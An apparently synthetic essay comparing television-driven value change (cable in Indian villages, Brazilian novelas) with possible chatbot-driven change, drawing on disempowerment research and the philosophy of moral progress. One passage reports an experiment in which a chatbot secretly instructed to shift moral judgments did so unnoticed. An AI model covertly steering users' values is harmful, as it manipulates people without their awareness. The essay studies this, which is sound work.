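# Whether value changes caused by television, radio and the press set the standard for judging those caused by AI

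## The comparison and why it matters

Newspapers, radio and television have changed what large numbers of people think is good, right or worth wanting. Social scientists have measured some of these changes, and a few are widely approved of. Hardly anyone regrets it, for example, when television makes a village less tolerant of wife-beating. AI systems may now be having similar effects. People ask chatbots for advice about marriage, money, and right and wrong, and early experiments suggest that the answers can change people's moral judgments. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether approval of some older changes should extend to those caused by AI.

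Suppose cable television arrives in one rural region, while people in a similar region take up chatbots on their phones instead. Researchers survey both regions before the change and again some years after. In both, the average number of children people want falls from 3.0 to 2.6, and the share who accept wife-beating falls by ten percentage points. The research is good enough that nobody seriously doubts that television caused the shift in one region and chatbots caused it in the other. Anyone who is pleased about the first region and alarmed about the second then needs to explain why they judge the two differently.

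The cable half of the comparison is close to real events. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) linked the arrival of cable in rural India to lower acceptance of domestic violence, and other economists have linked Brazilian novelas, prime-time serials that run for several months, to smaller families. Region-wide effects from chatbots are still conjecture.

### What a survey can and cannot settle

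A value change is a lasting change in what people hold to be good, right or worth wanting. New factual beliefs and passing moods don't count. A woman in the cable region who learns that a clinic in the next town offers contraception may plan differently without any change in what she wants. Her values have changed if she comes to think that a mother of two with a job lives as well as her own mother did with six children. Survey answers mix these kinds of change together. They can also reflect tact, since a year of watching city families on television may teach a respondent what an educated interviewer hopes to hear about beating.

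Even a perfect survey would leave the main question open. In itself, 2.6 is no better or worse than 3.0. A young wife may see the lower number as freedom, while her mother-in-law sees it as a loss. The figure on wife-beating feels different because nearly every reader already believes that beating is wrong and that less approval of it is therefore good. That judgment is sound, but it didn't come from a survey. A change in values also changes the standard people use to judge it. People in the region might have deplored the new attitudes beforehand and approve of them afterwards, and it isn't obvious why either judgment should take priority.

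Alarm about AI is often about disempowerment rather than values. Disempowerment is people's loss of the ability to steer the economy, culture or institutions they live in, whether or not they feel worse off. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people could stay prosperous while their influence shrinks. In the chatbot region, wives might be treated more kindly while, over the same years, residents lose most of their say over which attitudes spread there next.

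But whether something counts as a loss depends on what people had before. Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that slavery should become common. He thinks no generation really chooses the future as long as competition and drift are strong. If he is right, the chatbot region cannot lose control of its long-run fate, because it never had that control. Its inhabitants can still lose something smaller and more definite, such as influence over their own lives and surroundings.

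*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applies a related term, "situational disempowerment", to individuals. A person is disempowered in this sense to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. The researchers looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. In one example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might mislead her about what lives there, press her without her noticing into ranking economic needs above the forest, or draft a public comment that misstates her view. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for even the most common of these distortions.

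Sharma and colleagues distinguish all this from mere change in behavior, which technology causes constantly. On their account, we could infer nothing about disempowerment from the fall from 3.0 to 2.6 until we knew whether the people concerned saw their situation accurately and judged it by their own values. To find that out, we would have to examine how the influence worked.

Influence that changes someone's values is legitimate when its method gives no ground for complaint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on AI risks, says that experts often contrast rational persuasion with manipulation. Rational persuasion uses honest argument, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe, while manipulation pursues a goal without the target's full awareness or understanding. Researchers disagree about where the line falls in practice, and much of AI's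 influence is benign.

Television drama fits neither description well. *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India*, a National Bureau of Economic Research digest of the Indian research, reports the economists' suggestion that viewers copy lives that look desirable to them, without any explicit appeal from anyone. The viewer therefore gets no argument she could weigh and reject, but nobody need have deceived her or intended to influence her opinions. It is much easier to tell whether she has changed than whether she has grounds for complaint.

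### The parity argument

The case for treating the two regions alike runs as follows.

1. Television, radio and the press changed people's values, largely through exposure that nobody chose for that purpose.
2. Some of those changes were progress.
3. AI systems change people's values in the same sort of way.
4. Similar changes that come about in similar ways deserve the same verdict, unless someone shows a relevant difference.
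5. So where AI causes a change like the ones that were progress, that change is progress too.

This is the parity argument. Premise 1 includes the word "largely" because some broadcasters set out to reform their audiences, though most viewers watched for the story and most stations wanted viewers. Premise 4 requires consistency, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to treat the cases differently. Accepting the argument does not mean approving of AI in general. If chatbots made a region crueller, the argument would require us to judge them as we judge radio stations that preached hatred.

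The claim about AI in premise 3 has some experimental support. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people, most of them in their early twenties, to rate wrongs on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. Each participant then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with a neutral one. Where the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Where it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which the researchers took as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to influence them.

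How far this helps the parity argument is debatable. The sample is small, and two weeks is a short time over which to study values. The chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ones up. Extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway, though Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. The bigger limitation is that the researchers told their chatbot to persuade. People across a region who ask a chatbot about fevers and school fees are in a different position, closer to that of the cable viewers, and the experiment doesn't show how far their values would move.

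Robin Hanson's *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) makes an argument similar to the parity argument. Hanson, an economist, observes that human cultures are very malleable and have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. He expects those rates to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If they do, our descendants will soon hold values very unlike ours, even without AI. He concludes that most fear of AI with alien values is fear of change itself.

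The parity argument is easier to defend than Hanson's, because he compares the values of machines with those of future humans, while the parity argument concerns two causes of change in human values. One objection to Hanson, which Garfinkel raises in discussing a similar passage, is that biology strongly biases people toward certain values and an AI need not share that bias. This objection does not apply when chatbots change people's values, because those people are still human.

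### Three ways to resist it

Religious traditionalists often deny that the earlier changes were progress, as do some critics of Western cultural dominance. Hanson also objects, in a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, that modern societies make heroes of activists who push big cultural changes mostly unrelated to adaptive pressures, while hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have given way to a single elite one. Someone who thinks this can still insist on judging AI and earlier media by the same standard, and so judge the changes caused by chatbots as unfavorably as those caused by cable television.

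Zeynep Tufekci (2016), in *Kanye West, the Internet, and Cultural Evolution*, speaks for the more usual opinion. Tufekci grew up under a military dictatorship whose mass media denied that certain ethnic minorities existed, and learned about human rights mostly from distant sources. If culture only ever passed on what local elders wanted, she argues, we might still be keeping up practices that we now find abhorrent. It is a strong example, though it shows that influence from afar can be good and leaves open how often it is. (Doubts about the size of the effects are a separate matter. Iversen and Palmer-Jones, in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the Indian results but found no effect on uneducated women.)

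Another response is to deny that good results are enough to show that a value change was acceptable. The dispute is then between an outcome standard, which judges the change by whether the new values and the lives people lead by them are better, and a process standard, which judges it by how it came about, whatever the new values are.

Suppose two brothers gamble. The elder's wife goes through a year of bank statements with him, they argue about it for weeks, and he comes to think gambling is a poor way to spend his evenings. The younger's wife secretly asks his friends to turn cold whenever he mentions a bet, and he loses his taste for gambling without ever knowing why. Both men end up solvent and glad of the change. By the outcome standard the two cases deserve the same verdict, but by the process standard the younger brother has a complaint, even if he would laugh it off on finding out.

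People who judge by results tend to accept the parity argument. Others put process first, including Nora Ammann, who asks in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that AI neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. Sharma and colleagues lean the same way when they warn that even a well-meaning AI can disempower a user if it decides for her what is right or worth wanting. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes a parallel point about power: a system can improve outcomes and still be illegitimate if the people subject to it do not regard its rule as rightful. This is a looser test than whether people have a real ground for complaint, because it depends on what they believe about the system, and the younger brother believed nothing was wrong.

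The process standard does not by itself justify the intuition that cable's influence was acceptable and chatbots' is not. Nobody in the cable region agreed to let television serials change their idea of a good family. The changes in both regions would fail a strict enough process standard and pass a lax one. Defenders of the standard who want to treat the two cases differently have to find a feature of the process that chatbots have and cable lacked.

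The remaining objection to the comparison is that AI differs in kind from earlier media, so their record is the wrong guide. Kulveit and colleagues are the clearest example. They argue that earlier technologies remained tools of human culture, while AI could gradually replace the humans in it.

### Degree and kind

Here, a difference in kind means one that calls for a new standard of judgment, while a difference in degree calls at most for more caution under the existing standard. A car at 100 kilometers an hour differs in degree from the same car at 30. We judge both by the danger to other people, which is why we allow only the slower one outside a school. A difference in kind need not count against AI, because a new standard might be more favorable to it than the old one.

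Several of the best-supported worries about AI concern differences of degree from earlier media. The philosopher Robin McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, takes AI to be roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts and worries chiefly that a few powerful actors will come to dominate the arguments everyone else has to work with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported an AI advantage, which it traces to speed and to the volume of information AI delivers in each conversation. That strengthens McKenna's worry, since whoever controls the best systems gains leverage. But newspaper proprietors had leverage too, and greater speed and volume are differences of degree.

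According to the same work, the benefits of AI persuasion depend on what it displaces. This matters in practice for the chatbot region, where identical advice would do more good if it replaced a violent husband's opinion than if it replaced a frank talk with a sister.

A large enough difference in degree can still change what people ought to do. Hanson raises the possibility of a decade with as much cultural change as a thousand years would bring at present rates. Suppose the chatbot region went from 3.0 to 2.6 in one year and the cable region took fifteen. Parents, clergy and schools in the cable region would have had time to notice the shift, argue about it and resist the parts they thought wrong. Even if the standard for judging the shift were the same in both regions, there would still be good reason to slow the chatbots down or to test them before release, though hardly anyone thought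 of testing soap operas that way.

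## What television did to gender attitudes and family size

The imagined cable region took fifteen years to change, but the real Indian villages it is based on seem to have changed much faster. When interviewers returned, the villages had had cable for only six or seven months on average, and women were already giving different answers about wife-beating, the preference for sons and their own freedom. The evidence from Brazil covers two decades and is based on births rather than survey answers. Both cases support the first premise of the parity argument, that earlier media changed people's values, but in different ways and not equally well.

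### Attitudes after cable reached the village

Jensen and Oster used data from a survey of aging in India. Interviewers visited 2,700 households in 180 places in 2001, 2002 and 2003, and only 4 percent of the households dropped out. The places were in Delhi and the states of Bihar, Goa, Haryana and Tamil Nadu. Each household included someone aged 50 or over, and interviewers questioned every woman aged 15 or over. By Iversen and Palmer-Jones's count, 91 of the 180 places had cable throughout and 68 never got it, so the estimate of cable's effect depends on the 21 that gained it between the first and last visits.

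Cable usually came to a village when a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and a subscription, then charged neighbors within about a kilometer for a wire to their homes. The state broadcaster had offered mostly news and development programs, with a few serials, while cable offered game shows and soap operas. One very popular soap opera, whose title means "Because a Mother-in-Law Was Once a Daughter-in-Law, Also", was about a rich industrial family in Mumbai. Women in these shows often worked outside the home, ran businesses and had fewer children than village women did. In villages where cable arrived in 2002, the share of people who watched television at least once a week rose from 40 to 80 percent.

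Entrepreneurs went where the customers were, which meant richer and denser villages, so a plain comparison of places with and without cable would mislead. In the raw figures, women with cable are actually more accepting of beating. Much of the reason is Tamil Nadu, which had a lot of cable and also an unusually high reported acceptance of domestic violence. Jensen and Oster therefore compared each woman with herself at an earlier date, using an equation of this form:

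answer of woman *i* in year *t* = β × (1 if her village has cable in year *t*, otherwise 0) + γ*ᵢ* + δ*ₜ* + error

The term γᵢ accounts for everything about the woman that stays fixed over the three years, such as her religion or upbringing, and δₜ accounts for whatever shifted everyone's answers in a given year. β is the extra change among women whose village gained cable. It measures cable's effect only if, without cable, answers in those villages would have changed by the same amount as answers elsewhere.

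Comparing early and late adopters partly tests that assumption. In villages that got cable in 2003, answers hardly changed between 2001 and 2002, then improved sharply. In villages that got it in 2002, the improvement came a year earlier. Jensen and Oster also looked at five villages that got cable within about three months after a survey. At the time of that survey, the entrepreneur must already have been lining up customers. If general modernization had brought both cable and new attitudes, attitudes should already have been improving in these villages, but women's position had slightly worsened on the measures of autonomy and beating. Jensen and Oster acknowledge that three rounds of interviews cover a short period for ruling out a trend.

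They reported these sizes in their 2007 working paper:

| Outcome | Average in the sample | Change when cable arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Situations, out of six, in which a woman accepts a husband beating his wife | 1.6 | down 0.19 |
| Preference for a boy among women who want another child | 55 percent | down 12 percentage points |
| Index of women's autonomy | 0 (by construction) | up 0.19 standard deviations |
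| School enrollment of girls aged 6 to 10 | 75 percent | up about 6 percentage points |
| New births and pregnancies per woman per year | 0.14 | down 0.09 |

The autonomy index combines answers about who decides on health care, large purchases and family visits, whether a woman needs permission to go to the market or see friends, and whether she may keep money of her own. School enrollment showed no clear change for boys or for girls over ten.

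Jensen and Oster gauged the size of cable's effect by comparing it with schooling. In their sample, each extra year of education was associated with an autonomy score about 0.03 standard deviations higher, so on that measure the arrival of cable matched roughly five and a half years of school. The average woman had three and a half. This comparison sets an estimated effect beside a correlation, and women with more schooling differ from other women in many ways that school did not cause. By another of their comparisons, cable closed between 42 and 70 percent of the gap in attitudes between the villages and Delhi.

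### How much survives a second look

Although Iversen and Palmer-Jones could reproduce most of the Indian results, difficulties appeared once they took the indices apart.

After cable arrived, acceptance of wife beating fell for three of the six reasons in the survey. It fell by seven percentage points for a wife who cooks badly, almost four for one who neglects the children, and five for one who takes household money and misuses it or spends it on herself. There was no detectable change for a wife who shows disrespect, goes out without telling her husband, or is suspected of infidelity. Jensen and Oster describe the question about household money as one about a wife whose parents fail to hand over expected money or jewelry, but the survey team had replaced that question because the press was covering an alleged dowry murder in Tamil Nadu at the time.

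Without the altered question, the drop in the index shrinks from the published 0.16 situations to 0.11 and is only marginally significant. Iversen and Palmer-Jones also counted the women who rejected beating in all six situations, and found that cable made no difference to their number. So even if the famous result is entirely correct, it is limited to a fall in the number of situations in which women in the cable villages accepted beating.

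The unschooled women, on whom cable had no clear effect, made up 54 percent of the panel. The number of accepted situations fell by about 0.06 for them and 0.32 for women with some schooling, with a similar gap in the autonomy results. Jensen and Oster had noticed in 2007 that better-educated women responded more. They suggested that educated women might be better at processing information, or might simply watch more. Differences in viewing explain only part of the gap. In cable villages, among women with a television at home, 83 percent of those without schooling and 95 percent of those with schooling watched it every week. Of the unschooled women without a set, 38 percent watched somewhere. Many unschooled women must therefore have seen the serials without changing their answers.

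Another oddity is that autonomy improved almost at once among women in homes with no television. They may have watched at a neighbor's house or heard people talk about the programs. But Iversen and Palmer-Jones worry that something else that reached these villages at about the same time as cable may have changed attitudes. They add that without Tamil Nadu, none of the results on beating is statistically significant.

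The school enrollment results held up least well. Besides the survey, Jensen and Oster had used official school records from Tamil Nadu and concluded that enrollment rose with each year of cable. Iversen and Palmer-Jones found mistakes in the code that prepared these records and objected to the handling of villages that reported no pupils. They then added controls for the quality of school buildings and for teaching in English. For girls in the main cohort, the estimated gain per year of cable dropped from nearly 4 percent to about 0.1 percent. Apparently, villages that got cable earlier also tended to have better schools.

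Jensen and Oster published a response in 2014, and their critics published a rejoinder in 2015. Iversen and Palmer-Jones still regard the treatment of the empty schools as an error, and they report that Jensen and Oster later declined to answer further questions about how they had built the education data. The economist Berk Özler, however, objected to the replication, saying that editors usually tell researchers to cut such item-by-item analysis unless it yields important insights, which I think it does here.

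Anyone who wants to know whether a value changed has to know which opinions moved and which stayed put.

A more basic problem is that only 21 villages changed status. Iversen and Palmer-Jones simulated surveys of the same design and found that, with so few villages changing, researchers would usually miss effects as modest as those reported. A statistically significant result from such a small study may be a false positive, and if the effect is real, the study will tend to overstate it. The direction of the Indian findings is therefore more believable than their size, and the figure of five and a half years of schooling can't be taken literally.

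The earlier Indian serial *Hum Log* is another reason for caution. Its makers designed it to promote equality between the sexes, and it ran three times a week for eighteen months in 1984 and 1985, drawing up to 90 percent of the audience in the north. It did not raise viewers' awareness of women's issues, so a large and devoted audience was evidently not enough on its own. Rural India may have become more responsive to television by 2001, however, as Iversen and Palmer-Jones allow.

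### Smaller families in Brazil

*Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used far more data. The network Rede Globo began broadcasting in 1965 and soon had a near-monopoly on Brazilian novelas. Its signal reached 4 of Brazil's 3,659 census areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Richer regions tended to get it first. But governments handed out broadcasting licenses largely as political favors, which makes it less likely that Globo arrived in places where families were already shrinking.

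The families on screen were much smaller than those of the viewers. La Ferrara and colleagues coded 115 novelas that Globo showed in its two most popular slots between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had one. Brazil's fertility rate was 5.8 children per woman in 1970 and still 2.9 in 1991. Part of the reason was practical, since a novela revolves around four or five families and the cast would become unmanageable if each had six children. Some of the writers, working under military censorship, also used their plots to promote freedom and women's emancipation and to criticize machismo. But family planning was not an explicit theme, and the government had no policy of reducing births. For a time it was illegal to advertise contraceptives.

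The researchers used the censuses of 1970, 1980 and 1991 to compare areas before and after Globo's signal arrived. They also took a 5 percent sample of the 1991 census and used the ages of the children living at home to work out when each woman had given birth. In any one year, a woman had about a 9 percent chance of having a baby. Her chance was half a percentage point lower where Globo was available, a difference comparable to the effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012) attributes about 7 percent of the decline in fertility to the signal, based on the study's estimates.

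Women under 25 showed no clear effect. In the October 2008 version of the study, the yearly chance of a birth fell by 0.9 percentage points from 13.5 percent among women aged 25 to 34, and by 0.7 points from 5.7 percent among those aged 35 to 44. The drop was largest among poor women and those with no schooling. The estimates imply a drop of about 1.4 points for a woman with no schooling, which shrinks with each year of school and reaches zero between seven and eight years.

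That is the reverse of the Indian pattern. La Ferrara and colleagues reason that poorer and less educated Brazilians rarely saw small families elsewhere, in print or among their friends, so the novelas showed them more that was new. The argument is sensible, but it ought to apply to rural India too, where unschooled women barely responded. One difference is that Brazilians of every class watched the eight o'clock novela, which used everyday language and familiar settings. Whatever the explanation, the two studies together give no general rule about whose values television changes most.

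The Brazilian evidence on timing is much stronger than the Indian evidence. La Ferrara and colleagues followed areas from ten years before Globo's arrival to ten years after. Births began to fall relative to the national trend only when the signal arrived, and they stayed lower for the rest of the decade. There was no such fall in areas where the signal had reached only a neighboring area or had yet to arrive.

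### Whether the stories did it

Having a television changes how a household spends its evenings, whatever is on, so the researchers looked for evidence tying the fall in births to the novelas themselves. They began with children's names. In each of 366 areas, they checked whether the twenty most popular names for children born in 1994 included the name of a leading character from that year's novelas. They did in 33 percent of the areas with Globo and 8.5 percent of those without. Only 47 areas lacked the signal, but the gap is too wide to be chance. It shows that parents paid attention to the characters and liked them. However, parents can name a baby after a heroine without adopting her idea of a family, and data on babies' names leave out people who decided not to have a child.

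La Ferrara and colleagues also looked at a rival network, SBT, which began in 1980 and relied on imported shows, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births, and they suggest that viewers did not see their own lives in foreign stories. But in areas that had SBT and not Globo, the estimated fall in the yearly chance of a birth was 0.4 points, close to Globo's half a point. The margin of error was too wide to distinguish this fall from zero, but it remains possible that television lowered births regardless of what it showed.

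The most telling evidence concerns the ages of the characters in the novelas. Among women within four years of a leading character's age, births fell the following year by an extra 0.3 points, on top of a general fall of 0.45. Births also fell further after seasons in which a heroine moved up socially. A steady trend toward modern life could hardly explain these patterns, because the heroines' ages and fortunes varied from year to year. La Ferrara and colleagues still call their evidence on content only suggestive, because Globo's programs always arrived together with its signal.

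### When everyone gets the program at once

Because Globo spread slowly, the Brazilian researchers could compare places that had it with places that did not yet. In a famous American study from 2015, the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded that *16 and Pregnant*, a reality series on the cable channel MTV, had led to a sizable fall in teenage births. The series reached the whole country at once, leaving no region without it, so they compared places where MTV already had many viewers with places where it had few.

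Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2016), in *Does Reality TV Induce Real Effects?*, argued that birth rates in the two sorts of place had not been moving in parallel to begin with, and called the original results uninformative about the show's effect. In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions* (2018), they ran the same test on earlier data and found an "effect" long before the first broadcast. They also questioned the evidence that the show had got teenagers talking about pregnancy online. In *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, the link between the show and related tweets and searches disappeared or turned negative once they included the weeks without new episodes.

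Kearney and Levine (2016) replied to their critics and stood by their finding. They saw no sign of diverging trends within their own study period, 2005 to 2010. They argued that a false positive in one earlier period does not cancel a distinct break in trend when the show began, and that their results held under nearly all the alternative methods their critics had tried. The break in trend is a fair point. But if the method can find an effect before the show existed, its positive result for the show itself is much weaker evidence. The show may have reduced teenage births, but this comparison cannot establish that it did.

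Anyone with a phone and a connection could start using chatbots at about the same time, so their spread was more like that of MTV's series than that of Globo's signal, which reached different areas in different years. Researchers who want to measure chatbots' effect on a whole population will therefore have the same problem as those who studied the MTV series, because it will be hard to compare places that got chatbots early with places that got them late.

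### Values, knowledge and answers

Even if all the Indian numbers are right, a woman who now says that bad cooking doesn't justify a beating may have changed her mind, or she may only be giving the polite answer. Jensen and Oster acknowledge that they could not rule out the second possibility without observing people at home. They add that even a change in which answer seems correct may be a necessary step toward a change in behavior. That may be true, but a woman can learn which answer is polite without changing her values.

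Answers about cooking and children changed, while those about infidelity did not. This is slight evidence of a real shift in opinion about which faults deserve punishment, because someone who only wanted to please would presumably reject beating in every case. The study covered too few villages to rely heavily on this pattern.

Births are harder to misreport, because an interviewer can see the baby. If women in the villages with cable had merely started underreporting their children, women over 35 should have done so too, but the number of births they reported did not change. Even so, a change in behavior may not reflect a change in values, since people also act differently when they learn new facts. Jensen and Oster cite an Indian villager who learned from television that electric fans help with the heat and bought one. Presumably he already wanted to be cool and had only learned how. Parents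 who keep a daughter in school may likewise have learned that education pays better than they thought. Another villager said he often helped his wife clean the house, but he complained that this was because women now did less work and only wanted to watch television. His household had become more equal, though he gave no sign of believing that it should be.

Births can also fall without people wanting fewer children. Among Indian women aged 35 or under, new births and pregnancies fell by 0.14 a year from an average of 0.21. A decline of two thirds after some months of cable is hard to take at face value. More important, the share of these women who wanted another child did not clearly change. Interviewers never asked how many more children they wanted, so the survey might have missed a fall in that number, but Jensen and Oster tentatively suggest that couples were postponing births, and couples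 who wait longer between children can still have the same number overall.

Brazilian women were having fewer children mostly because they stopped earlier. At 24, the average woman had one child in both 1970 and 1991. Women in their early forties had had an average of 6.4 children in 1970 and 4.9 in 1991. Stopping after a certain number of children is a better sign of wanting that number than leaving longer gaps between births. But some women may have always wanted the number they stopped at, and stopped there once sterilization became available. La Ferrara and colleagues could not check this directly because the census did not include questions about attitudes.

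In Brazil, women viewers close in age to the heroine of the eight o'clock novela had fewer babies the next year. Easier access to birth control cannot explain this, because the supply of contraceptives did not rise and fall with the heroine's age. A more natural explanation is that these viewers saw someone like themselves living well with a small family and came to want something similar. That inference is indirect, and the additional drop in births among these women was small. The finding is still better evidence of a change in values than the Indian survey, even though only the Indian researchers asked women for their opinions.

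## The view that better results make the change legitimate

If the Indian findings are right, and if women who stop excusing beatings also come to suffer fewer of them (which the Indian survey did not measure), then a woman in one of the cable villages is beaten less often and can see a doctor without asking permission. She is better off, whatever we think of television, because pain is bad for her whether or not she likes the serials. By the outcome standard, the change was progress, even if the entrepreneur with the satellite dish only wanted subscribers.

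People often benefit from things they never agreed to. A landlord who digs a well for his horses may save a village from cholera, and nobody asks whether the villagers consented. A critic will answer that a serial, unlike a well, changes people's values, but those values often matter most to somebody else. When the younger of the two gambling brothers lost his taste for betting, the change mostly concerned his own life, whereas a mother-in-law who thinks a careless cook deserves a slap is a danger to her son's wife. If a soap opera changed the mother-in-law's mind without her noticing, she may have some complaint about the method, but it is hard to see how that could outweigh the younger woman's interest in not being hit. The same should hold if a chatbot changed her mind in the same way.

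### What philosophers count as progress

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell start from examples of moral progress, such as the decline of slavery, the growing equality of women and the end of the cruelest punishments, and sort them into ten types. One type is "proper moralization", in which people rightly come to see as wrong something they used to think permissible. Their examples include foot-binding, dueling and forced sex within marriage. Lower tolerance of wife-beating fits this type easily, but smaller families have no obvious place among the ten.

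Buchanan and Powell also consider how a change came about. If a natural change in the environment had wiped out infectious diseases, the world would be better, but they would not call that moral progress. The emperor Caracalla's edict of 212, which gave Roman citizenship to free men throughout the empire, comes closer. Some historians suspect that he only wanted taxes, soldiers and quiet provinces. Buchanan and Powell allow a weaker sense of "moral progress" that covers such selfishly motivated improvements, but progress in their robust sense must involve people's moral capacities, such as moral reasoning and sympathy.

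Broadcasters look much like Caracalla, since most of them only wanted an audience. Their viewers are a more promising case, because Buchanan and Powell count a change as robust progress if it either comes about through moral capacities or improves them. A viewer who begins to feel for a beaten wife has improved one of her moral capacities, whatever the scriptwriter intended. In any case, someone who judges by results can accept calling the change a "mere improvement", because the label makes no difference to whether wives are beaten.

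Buchanan and Powell also warn that such judgments apply only to particular areas. A gain in one area may come with a loss in another, and there may be no way to tell which was larger. Gains also do not always last. Their reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that they call moral inclusiveness, the widening of the class of beings who count morally, a "luxury good" that is likely to be widespread and stable only in highly favorable conditions. Anyone who judges by results should therefore be cautious about results measured within months of cable's arrival.

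Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, looks for a way to recognize progress without assuming in advance which norms are better. She argues that if a society changed its norms through learning or discovery, we have reason to believe it changed them for the better. People can discover better norms by reducing their biases or through "experiments in living", in which they try out a new arrangement and see how it goes. Her evidence comes from Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all experimented with free labor after slavery ended. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how freed people disputed the terms of their labor. In all three countries, their participation led to more freedom than many white abolitionists' abstract arguments would have produced.

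Anderson treats the process as evidence about the result, so she opposes the outcome standard less than she first appears to. Television does poorly by her test, though. A serial about a contented small family is like an experiment in living that nobody carried out, because a scriptwriter made up the results. In Brazil, at least, the actual experiment came later, when women had fewer children and their sisters and neighbors could see how they got on.

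Philip Kitcher (2022) measures progress by the problems a society overcomes, rather than by its distance from some ideal. He draws on the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love. He separates problems of exclusion, where others ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from problems of false consciousness, where the oppressed do not complain because they have absorbed the judgments around them. A woman who thinks she deserves her beatings suffers from false consciousness, and on Kitcher's account a village that overcomes this problem has made progress.

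Kitcher would still want a better way of reaching those results. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he recommends conversations that include the perspective of everyone affected, and he thinks this method could have made past progress faster and more thorough. He also liked his interviewer's suggestion of using technology for social experiments, provided that all participants give informed consent, which cable viewers did not do.

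### Novels and the rights of strangers

If good changes in values are legitimate only when they come about in an approved way, we may have to think less of some changes that nearly everyone admires. The historian Lynn Hunt argues in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007) that eighteenth-century novels helped make equal rights seem self-evident. In her words, which appear in The American Prospect's *Inventing Human Rights*, readers "learned to extend their purview of empathy" from aristocrats to servants, sailors and middle-class girls. The Harvard Gazette (2008) reports her conclusion that equality has to be learned.

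Hunt's main examples are novels written as letters, above all Samuel Richardson's *Pamela* and *Clarissa* and Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Julie*. These books let readers closely follow a young woman defending her independence, though they contained nothing about constitutions, as the historian David Bell explains in the London Review of Books. The philosopher Denis Diderot caught himself calling out warnings to Richardson's characters, and one reader of *Julie* reported howling like an animal at the end. Hunt discusses such reactions alongside a rapid change of opinion about torture. When Voltaire took up the case of Jean Calas, a Protestant wrongly executed in the 1760s, he did not at first think it worth mentioning that Calas had been broken on the wheel. By the 1780s almost all educated Europeans condemned torture.

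According to Leebaw's (2008) review of Hunt's *Inventing Human Rights*, Hunt thinks novels such as *Pamela* were powerful because they "cast a spell" instead of moralizing. If so, readers changed because the story made them weep, not because they weighed and accepted a case for the rights of servants. Soap operas may have changed viewers in much the same way. Anyone who judges a value change solely by how it was brought about would have to regard this part of the history of human rights as tainted. Open political argument came later. On Hunt's account, once the French had declared the rights of man, excluded groups claimed them too, and between 1789 and 1792 Protestants, Jews and some free black men gained political rights.

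Hunt's evidence is much weaker than the Brazilian evidence on births, because nobody can compare towns that had *Pamela* with similar towns that did not. Novels may well have helped the cause of human rights, but nobody knows how much. Bell points out that theater and painting began to draw audiences into private scenes in the same decades, and that Christian ideas about sin were losing influence. Many people who fought for the rights of man read no novels at all. In 1790 a speaker in Toulouse explained equal rights in the local dialect to guardsmen who probably knew no standard French. Leaders of the counter-revolution, on the other hand, had certainly read novels. Sympathy for heroines did not bring women rights either. Leebaw recalls that Olympe de Gouges, who demanded them, was guillotined, and that by Hunt's own account novels also sensationalized violence against women.

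### Wants that fit poor options

One can also defend television by denying that it steered its viewers. People have adaptive preferences when they want less because their options are poor. Jon Elster, who introduced the term, had in mind the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. According to a review of Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thought such preferences irrational because they form unconsciously. They are a problem for any government that relies on what people say they want. If wives say they are content, such a government will change nothing, even if they are content only because they have never had anything else to hope for.

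In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, and admits that it goes against what many women have wanted for themselves. To limit the paternalism, she makes having each capability the political goal and leaves its use to the individual. For example, a woman should be able to take a job but may turn one down.

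Khader is more reluctant to call anyone irrational. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed in conditions unfavorable to flourishing, and that people might give up if they examined it and lived in better conditions. She warns outsiders against seeing such preferences everywhere. A woman who risks HIV because refusing unprotected sex would anger her husband may care a great deal about her health but judge that she can't do without his income and protection. Outsiders also mistake unfamiliar ways of living well for deprivation, and anyone who sees only a lack of choices in the life of a mother of six risks making that mistake.

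These ideas can be used to argue that television freed people in the villages. The values women held before cable also came from influences nobody had agreed to, including a lack of other examples and elders who benefited from obedience. A serial about a wife who runs a business lets a viewer imagine one more kind of life, so whatever she then wants, she has chosen it from a wider range.

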